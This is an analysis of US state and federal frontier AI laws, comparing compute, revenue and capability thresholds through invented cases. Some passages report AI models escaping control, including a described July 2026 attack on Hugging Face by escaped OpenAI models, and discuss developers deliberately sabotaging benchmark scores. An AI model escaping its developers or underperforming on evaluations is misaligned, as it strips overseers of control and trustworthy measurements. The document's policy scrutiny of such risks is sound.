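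The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. It would fall below the threshold if only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024. The law doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission's guidelines usually count that compute if the data is private.

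A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer can therefore enter the lower tier on the first day of a large training run. For the upper tier, the law counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

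| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each newly released frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
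| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation | No | Yes |

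The lack of civil penalties considerably weakens the lower tier. A developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical incident but faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't, though its safety staff can still sue over retaliation. Even in the upper tier, the maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold.

The upper tier requires a frontier model as well as high revenue, so it leaves out large firms from other industries that a revenue test alone would cover. The revenue threshold can still exempt small but important developers from the tier's heavier duties.

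### How revenue entered the bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The March version was mainly about whistleblowers and the CalCompute public cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Wiener added the publication and reporting duties after the working group finished its report. The 8 July version covered any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

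The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the revenue condition for its hearing on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to it. Under the proposal, a large developer must also have more than 100 million dollars in annual revenue. The committee noted that the working group had found compute inadequate on its own, and argued that the bill should not burden small startups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

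The committee quoted the working group's advice to use compute as a first filter, but not its warning against ordinary measures of company size. The revenue threshold still fits the group's broader advice to match the threshold to the law's purpose, since one purpose of SB 53 was to protect startups.

Amendments on 5 September raised the revenue threshold to 500 million dollars, created the two tiers, and limited most duties to frontier models. Under the July text, a company with one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its smaller foundation models, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some of them posed no material risk.

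In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these and other changes to "opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for the higher revenue figure. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

The main trade groups, at least in public, argued against any revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek and the working group's warning. They were right that revenue is a poor guide to danger, but they described the September bill as covering only companies above 500 million dollars, which overlooked the lower tier. Dropping the revenue condition would have extended the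 heavier duties only to low-revenue developers with models above 10^26 operations, not to a small company with a dangerous model trained with less compute.

Revenue is a more practical criterion than the training cost in SB 1047, because a company can read it from its accounts and it does not depend on chip prices. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is in the lower tier however cheap computing becomes, and moves to the upper tier if its revenue is high enough.

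### Where capability went

No capability test decides which developers SB 53 covers. Capability appears instead in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
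- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The July version had a separate definition of "dangerous capability" that included assisting in a cyberattack. The September amendments merged this definition into that of catastrophic risk and kept only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that writes attack code for criminals who direct each step therefore no longer meets the cyberattack condition, however much damage the attack does. But the amendments also broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

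SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what precautions it then takes. This resembles Heim and Koessler's plan to use compute as a filter and then use test results to decide which expensive safeguards are needed, but under SB 53 the developer chooses the tests and the thresholds. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but cannot require a stricter one.

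### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors but had only $20 million in revenue last year. It trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $417 million at $2 per chip-hour. This much compute makes the laboratory a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large one, so it needs no safety framework. If it uses the model only internally, it does not have to publish anything about the model, because the basic report is due only on release.

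The laboratory would count as a large frontier developer if a company with 1 billion dollars in revenue controlled it, since the law adds their revenues together. The law does not add the revenue of an investor without control. If the laboratory's own revenue jumps to 3 billion dollars in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

If a bank with $10 billion in revenue uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the total includes the original training run. The bank is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold, and the bank itself used only a thousandth of that. If a court instead credited the bank with the original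 developer's compute, the bank would have all the duties of a large frontier developer.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, unlike SB 1047 and the European Commission's guidelines. The trade groups asked for wording that would end the original developer's responsibility once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified the model, but the final law does not include that wording.

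On the narrower reading, two companies could also pass the compute threshold together without either becoming a frontier developer. If one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be covered.

Shrike, another invented model, can break into power companies' networks without human help. Training it took 5 × 10^25 operations and cost about 69 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour. Its training compute is below the law's threshold, so Shrike is not a frontier model. If its developer has trained nothing larger, the developer has no duties under the law, even if it earns billions. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it, and no official can designate Shrike as covered.

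If the developer has trained another model above 10^26 operations, the whistleblower rules protect its safety staff when they warn the attorney general about Shrike, because those rules cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models. The Legislature knew about this gap and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may call for additional legislation.

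### The annual review

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It accepted public comments on them until 1 June 2026. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria closely match the practical considerations in the working group's report. The department must also consider international thresholds and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

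The department can propose capability criteria, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt them. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to include poorly resourced developers or those well behind the frontier. Requiring a new law protects companies from sudden changes, but it makes the definitions harder to update. LawAI had argued that quick and easy updates should be a central part of the design.

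Under the statute, the definition of frontier model is meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The rough projection given earlier puts the largest training runs at about 10^27 operations by autumn 2026, which suggests a higher compute threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt developers that have fallen behind, but it would also widen the gap that Shrike falls into.

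### Reactions and the first disputes

Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter to the Legislature, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and approved of exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying would cost it relatively little, while its competitors would be held to similar standards. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

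OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants part of this request by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Meta called the signed law a positive step.

Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and many AI safety groups supported it. They continued to support it even after the September amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

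The first public disputes under the law have involved OpenAI, which is far above both thresholds. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so neither allegation establishes a violation.

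These disputes provide little information about developers near the thresholds. Developers do not have to state a new model's training compute in their basic report on it, and the state keeps incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first incident report by January 2027, but without naming companies. A developer that wrongly estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore go unnoticed. Bommasani and colleagues warned of this problem with letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies.

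The law's definition of an incident has caused more problems than its thresholds. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted financial and property damage, so it might have covered the attack.

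In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Legislature could restore the July wording without changing the compute or revenue threshold.

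## New York's RAISE Act: from compute cost to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the Legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers based on how much they had spent on training compute. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul made the change a condition of signing, and it removed most or all of the duties from some developers that the Legislature had meant to cover.

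### The version passed in June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), rests on two definitions:

frontier model = (more than 10^26 operations AND compute cost above $100 million) OR (distilled from such a model AND compute cost above $5 million)

large developer = has trained at least one frontier model AND has spent over $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models

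Only large developers had duties. Before deploying a frontier model, they had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. They could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

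The bill calculated compute cost much as SB 1047 had, from average cloud prices at the start of training. It counted only the "final training run", which left out failed runs and experiments. Unlike SB 1047, it did not adjust the dollar figures for inflation.

Anyone who trained a frontier model directly had spent more than $100 million on it and so passed the total spending threshold. The threshold therefore mattered only for companies that relied on distillation. It had no time limit, so a company could pass it over several years.

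### The rule for distilled models

In *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Bores said the distillation rule was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese developer whose cheaply trained models had surprised the industry. A law that applied only to the largest training runs would cover the first company to build a dangerous model but miss a company that copied its abilities for a fraction of the cost. Bores wanted the rule to apply to successors of the DeepSeek models that had already attracted attention. He accepted that it would not apply to those models themselves, because he thought the models they had learned from were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

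The rule covered much smaller models than the main definition did. At $2 per chip-hour and under the assumptions used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of 10^26.

But the total spending threshold made the rule much weaker against a company like DeepSeek. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have needed 17 of them to pass $100 million and become a large developer. Until then it would have had no duties, even if its first model was as capable as the one it copied.

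The definition of distillation was also hard to apply. It required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" but didn't specify a test. A company that trained on another developer's outputs might not know whether the original model had passed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, because many developers keep those figures secret. The rule also didn't count a model distilled from another distilled model as a frontier model.

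The rule would have worked better for leading companies' own products. These companies often train one very large model and then distil a cheaper version for everyday use. If that version cost more than $5 million to train, the company would have had to meet the same duties before deploying it.

The bill placed no duties on people who did ordinary, inexpensive fine-tuning of someone else's model. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described one such case, in which researchers spent about $25 fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it became broadly malicious.

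### Why summaries of the original bill disagree

Some later accounts define a large developer incorrectly. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original law as covering companies that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending. The bill texts, with print dates from Open States, show the source of the first account and disprove the second.

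| Text | Directly trained frontier model | Distilled frontier model | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March and 3 June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations AND more than $100 million | Any model distilled from one of these | One frontier model costing more than $5 million AND more than $100 million in total |
| 9 June 2025, the version passed | No change | Same, AND more than $5 million | One frontier model AND more than $100 million in total |
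| 2026 amendment | Foundation model AND more than 10^26 operations | No separate rule | Frontier developer AND more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |

Cooley's figures match the wording of the two earlier texts. The Legislature moved the $5 million figure from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model. Bores had already described it that way in May. Under the earlier wording, a company that was already a large developer would have had duties for every model it distilled from a frontier model, even if the distilled model cost $50,000. None of the texts has an annual spending test.

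The New York State Senate text of March 2025 also used compute cost to set fines. The maximum was 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A developer that had spent $400 million would have faced maximum fines of $20 million and $60 million. Each large developer also had to report its total compute cost to the attorney general every year. The Senate text of 3 June replaced the percentages with fixed amounts and dropped the annual report, so the state would no longer have routinely received the figure that determined who was covered.

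### Why the sponsors preferred spending

The March 2025 text of the RAISE Act included the spending test four months before a California committee proposed adding a revenue test to SB 53, so the sponsors did not originally choose spending as an alternative to California's test. Bores told the podcast that the main definition of a frontier model was similar to "what was in California", apparently meaning SB 1047.

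Critics of earlier bills had often objected that they would cover startups, and Bores said he chose the $100 million threshold to avoid this. He estimated that it would apply to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. The bill also exempted academic research at accredited universities, because he thought universities had less incentive to skip safety steps for profit.

The case for a spending test rather than a revenue test became clearer after California adopted its law. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which had no revenue but was thought to be training large models. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that many developers raise millions or billions from investors while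 earning little, and that a spending test would also cover Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue.

Spending is a better criterion than revenue for covering a model as soon as it poses a risk, because a laboratory has to pay for a large training run before it can sell the resulting model. A revenue test may not apply until a year or more after the risk appears. But the New York test had the same weakness as SB 1047's. It required a model to cost more than $100 million as well as pass 10^26 operations, so cheaper chips would have moved large models out of its scope.

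### Lobbying against the bill

Bores told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025) that he sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and a second in December, and received detailed edits both times. He told Transformer that some venture capital groups declined to comment on the drafts and then spent heavily to stop the bill.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than 6 million times. Some ads warned that overregulation could eliminate thousands of technology jobs in New York, and others called the act bad for startups. The trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress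 asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill had no clear policy rationale and that nothing showed an urgent need for it.

The claim about startups was weak, because a startup could spend $100 million training frontier models before it had any duties under the bill. Bores answered the claim about jobs in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion article. He pointed out that New York had imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017 and on any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and that Wall Street had not moved away. He also argued that if one company cuts its safety testing from six months to three and releases its model first, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same, so the state should set a minimum for all of them.

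*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors' statement on the day of signing, put opponents' spending in the "millions" but gave no breakdown. Transformer found much smaller amounts in public records.

### Hochul's rewrite

In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the Legislature changes it the following year through a "chapter amendment". Hochul used this process to replace almost the whole RAISE Act. On 9 December 2025 she sent legislators a draft that crossed out their text and inserted the text of California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies and startups had been asking for a bill closer to California's.

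The draft replaced the spending criterion with a revenue criterion and removed the distillation rule. This helps both foreign and American companies that distil smaller models or have little revenue. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an anonymous source as saying, "They just let China off the hook." That is an exaggeration, because a Chinese developer that makes a model available in New York still has duties if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

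Lapowsky's sources disagreed with Governor Hochul's office about her motives. One thought she feared Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had just begun advertising against Bores's campaign for Congress. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. The local trade group Tech:NYC had reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, so Hochul's draft went further than at least one industry group had asked.

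Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators had won back several provisions, though none restored its original coverage. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can bring fines of $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote Hochul's explanation that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of duties that depended on what was "reasonable" or "appropriate", but it does not explain why she changed the trigger from compute cost to revenue. A threshold of $100 million of compute at published cloud prices is about as specific as one of $500 million in revenue.

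The law that Hochul signed still contained the compute-cost definitions, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained. Gounardes introduced the agreed replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S8828, on 8 January. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the Assembly passed the bill on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. On a literal reading, the Legislature's version was therefore in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the law to January 2027.

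### Who left the law's scope

S8828 uses the same two tiers as SB 53, with the same definitions. The next table applies both versions of the RAISE Act to invented cases, assuming a compute price of $2 per chip-hour in every case except Heron.

| Case | Version passed in June 2025 | S8828 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $417 million | All duties | Lower-tier duties, with no civil penalties |
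| Company distils four models, each with 2 × 10^25 operations, for $111 million in total | All duties | No duties |
| Developer trains Kestrel, a satellite-image model, with 2 × 10^26 operations for $278 million | All duties | Probably no duties, because Kestrel is not a foundation model |
| Developer trains Heron, a general model, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $1 per chip-hour, for $83 million | No duties | Duties depend on revenue |

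The laboratory in the first row would have needed a safety protocol under the Legislature's version, and could not have released its model if the risk was unreasonable. Under S8828, it would have only light duties, as under SB 53, and would face no civil penalties. Its safety staff could sue over retaliation in California, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions. New York's March 2025 text had included them.

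The laboratory would have even fewer duties if it kept its model private. In the Legislature's version, "deploy" included most internal use, so the laboratory would have needed a safety protocol before using the model in its own business. S8828 defines deployment as making a model available to others. It requires only large frontier developers to provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

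The law no longer covers the company with four distilled models. Suppose the original model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train. S8828 counts compute used to modify an existing foundation model, but a new model trained on another model's outputs is probably not a modification, so the original model's operations do not count. Each distilled model therefore used a fifth of the threshold compute. Even if the company earned $10 billion a year, it would have no duties under S8828 unless it had also trained a larger model.

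Heron shows that the amendment, S8828, extended coverage in some respects. It removed the $100 million condition, so the law covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however cheap computing becomes. The law also applies from the start of training, whereas the version passed in June covered only developers who had already trained a frontier model. An efficient company with high revenue could therefore have more duties under the final law than under the original.

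Unlike California's law, S8828 also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the new office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves covered and question any absences. A missing company's revenue may be public, but its training compute often is not, so the list will probably be more useful for checking well-known companies than obscure ones.

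### The case for the same rules in every state

Supporters of the rewrite argued that developers should not face a different law in each state. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final law as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes Hochul as saying it created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Hochul signed the law about a week after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws.

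Bores agreed that 50 permanent sets of rules would be bad, and said he would prefer a federal law. But he argued that states can test ideas before Congress adopts the best of them, and can correct mistakes sooner. He pointed out that New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27. Making every state copy the first state's law would prevent this kind of experiment.

Lapowsky also objected to copying California because a second identical law adds little except another attorney general who can enforce it. When a state copies another's privacy law, its residents gain new rights. SB 53 instead requires a company to publish its safety plans and manage its risks, and the results are available to people everywhere.

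The argument for uniformity is stronger for duties than for triggers. Developers of this size know their revenue and can calculate their compute costs, so applying two tests would take little extra work. Separate reporting deadlines and safety documents are a greater burden. Yet the New York compromise adopted California's trigger, where uniformity saves companies the least work, while keeping a different deadline for incident reports and adding new filings. The shared trigger did also benefit some companies by giving them fewer duties.

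### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on Monday, 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that Pritzker signed it on the Monday. The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

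The Illinois law applies to frontier AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. DLA Piper (2026) calls its scope "very similar" to that of the California and New York laws, so its compute threshold is presumably also 10^26 operations. Like New York, Illinois requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, the Daily Herald reported.

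Illinois uses California's narrower trigger and differs mainly in requiring these developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. New York's March 2025 text contained a similar audit duty with the same 90-day allowance, but legislators removed that duty before passing the bill.

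In response to concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, legislators amended the audit provisions to clarify who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, so the laboratory that spent $417 million on training but earned $20 million would not need an auditor in Illinois either.

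## US federal bills from 2023 to 2025

Between September 2023 and September 2025, members of Congress and one advocacy group drafted at least six proposals for federal requirements for advanced AI. Three were introduced as bills, and none of those reached a committee vote. The proposals included some triggers that California and New York did not use, such as benchmark scores and the number of users.

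| Proposal | Compute figure | Other conditions | Main duty | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | None | Sophisticated general-purpose model OR high-risk use | Obtain a licence | Not specified |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, December 2023 | None | About 1 billion parameters AND potentially dangerous abilities AND (over 100,000 monthly outputs OR over 30,000 monthly users) | Disclose training data and other facts | Federal Trade Commission, for outputs and users only |
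| Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024 | 10^24 for the second of four tiers | A score of 80% on a listed benchmark moves a model to the third tier | Monthly tests in the second tier, permits in the third | A new agency |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | 10^26 | General-purpose OR intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Obtain a licence before release | Not specified, but with regular review |
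| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | 10^26 | Nearly the same, AND accessible to US users | Evaluate before release, with a possible ban | Congress, advised by the Commerce Department |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | 10^26 | None | Take part in government testing before release | Congress, by approving a rule from the Energy Secretary |

### A licence for models like GPT-4

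Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license AI companies. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, as recorded in AGORA, covered developers of either "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

The framework's only guide to what "sophisticated" meant was GPT-4. It would therefore have required licences at around GPT-4's level of compute, about a fifth of the level at which Executive Order 14110, signed the following month, required only reports. CSET commented that licensing AI developers would first require defining its key elements.

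Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework* reports that all the witnesses at a September hearing, including one from Nvidia, considered it a good start. But large companies can afford licences more easily than their new competitors can, so Microsoft's support is weak evidence about the cost to smaller firms.

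Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. No licensing bill followed, and the two senators' 2025 bill required testing instead of a licence.

### A trigger based on users and outputs

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) on 22 December 2023. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules on what developers must disclose about their training data, their models' limits and their test results. The FTC would have had to consider including training compute in those disclosures, but the bill did not use compute to determine which developers were covered.

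The bill borrowed the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and lowered the size from tens of billions of parameters to one billion. It then added a test of how much people used the model:

covered = foundation model AND (more than 100,000 outputs a month OR more than 30,000 users a month)

The output figure would nearly always determine coverage, because 30,000 users would produce 100,000 outputs with only three or four requests each. A university demonstration with 1,000 daily users making four requests each would generate about 120,000 outputs a month. The bill also applied to non-profit organisations, so the university could have been covered. This fits poorly with Beyer's stated aim, reported by the Falls Church News-Press (2023), of protecting small deployers and researchers while seeking transparency from the "highest-impact foundation models". The FTC could have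 raised both figures by regulation.

Beyer also wanted to help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work, but the borrowed definition suited this purpose poorly because it covered only models with potentially dangerous abilities. The bill's findings cite Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes image generators. An image generator can copy a photographer's style without having potentially dangerous abilities, so its developer could have argued that the bill did not apply.

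A 2026 version deals with both problems. According to PolicyRisk, its threshold is 10 million monthly users, more than 300 times the original figure. Models are covered if they either meet this threshold or are high-risk, so a model no longer has to be dangerous to be covered.

### Four tiers of concern

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill on 9 April 2024. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in the group's *Release* (2024) that private AI companies lack the right incentives to fully address the risks. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers. The blogger thezvi went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB*.

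Each tier had a definition based on capability, and a number served as a provisional substitute at the bottom of the scale:

- Tier 1, low concern, was for systems with no abilities likely to pose major security risks. At first, this meant any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. It carried no duties.
- Tier 2, medium concern, was for systems with a small chance of acquiring such an ability. At first, this meant 10^24 FLOP or more, unless the system belonged in a higher tier. Developers had to register their training plans and test the system every month.
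- Tier 3, high concern, was for systems that had at least one such ability, or whose abilities were at or very near the frontier. Developers needed separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment.
- Tier 4, extremely high concern, had no definition yet. The agency had 12 months to write one and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment.

Dunlin, the invented network-breaking model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would start in Tier 2 because of its compute. Before training, its developer would register the training run's maximum compute, purpose and location. If Dunlin scored 82% on one of the bill's listed benchmarks in the fourth month of training, the developer would have to report the score and stop training, because a score of 80% or more on any of these benchmarks moves a system to Tier 3. To continue, the developer would have to apply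 for a permit, which a panel of three officials called "AI Judges" should decide on within 60 days.

Capability therefore overrides compute here while a model is still being trained. Every federal and state design based on 10^26 operations alone would have failed to cover Dunlin. But the monthly tests begin only at 10^24 FLOP. A version of Dunlin trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would stay in Tier 1, where nobody has to test it, unless the agency changed the rules. The 10^24 threshold also counted only the "final training run", so a developer might have stayed in Tier 1 by splitting the work into two runs. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal had the same gap.

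A developer could also keep a model in Tier 2 by making it do badly on the tests. The bill made intentional sabotage of a benchmark score a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Thezvi thought it should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

Some systems could get lighter treatment without moving down a tier. Developers of narrow tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Tools for locating mineral deposits also qualified, so the developer of Kestrel, the satellite-image model, would have had a good case for using the form. Thezvi objected to the inclusion of image generators and argued that the fast track should depend on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. Jules Robins, who also reviewed the bill and broadly favoured it, warned that a model trained for a narrow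 task such as predicting supply and demand might develop broad abilities.

The 10^24 threshold was low. On the assumptions used earlier, that much compute costs about 1.4 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour, and Claude 2 used nearly four times that much compute. Thezvi supported most of the bill but wanted a higher threshold. Three months earlier, an essay in Ben's Bites (2024) had objected that many AI safety groups were proposing limits that would have banned the open release of existing models. CAIP's Tier 2 would have required registration and tests instead of imposing a ban. But an open model that reached Tier 3 would have needed a permit, and thezvi did not see how such a model could meet the bill's criteria for safe deployment.

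### Who could move the tiers

CAIP gave its proposed agency much more freedom to change the test than any of the bills in Congress did. The agency could revise technical definitions by rule, and had to review the Tier 3 thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Thezvi pointed out that this wording required the agency to check only whether the thresholds were strict enough, and suggested that it should also have to remove unnecessary ones.

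The bill also let a court overturn the agency's decision to make a definition stricter only if the agency had exceeded its authority or there was clear and convincing evidence that overturning the decision would not pose major security risks. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of thezvi's review, called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could easily make permits harder to get but had to justify making them easier to get.

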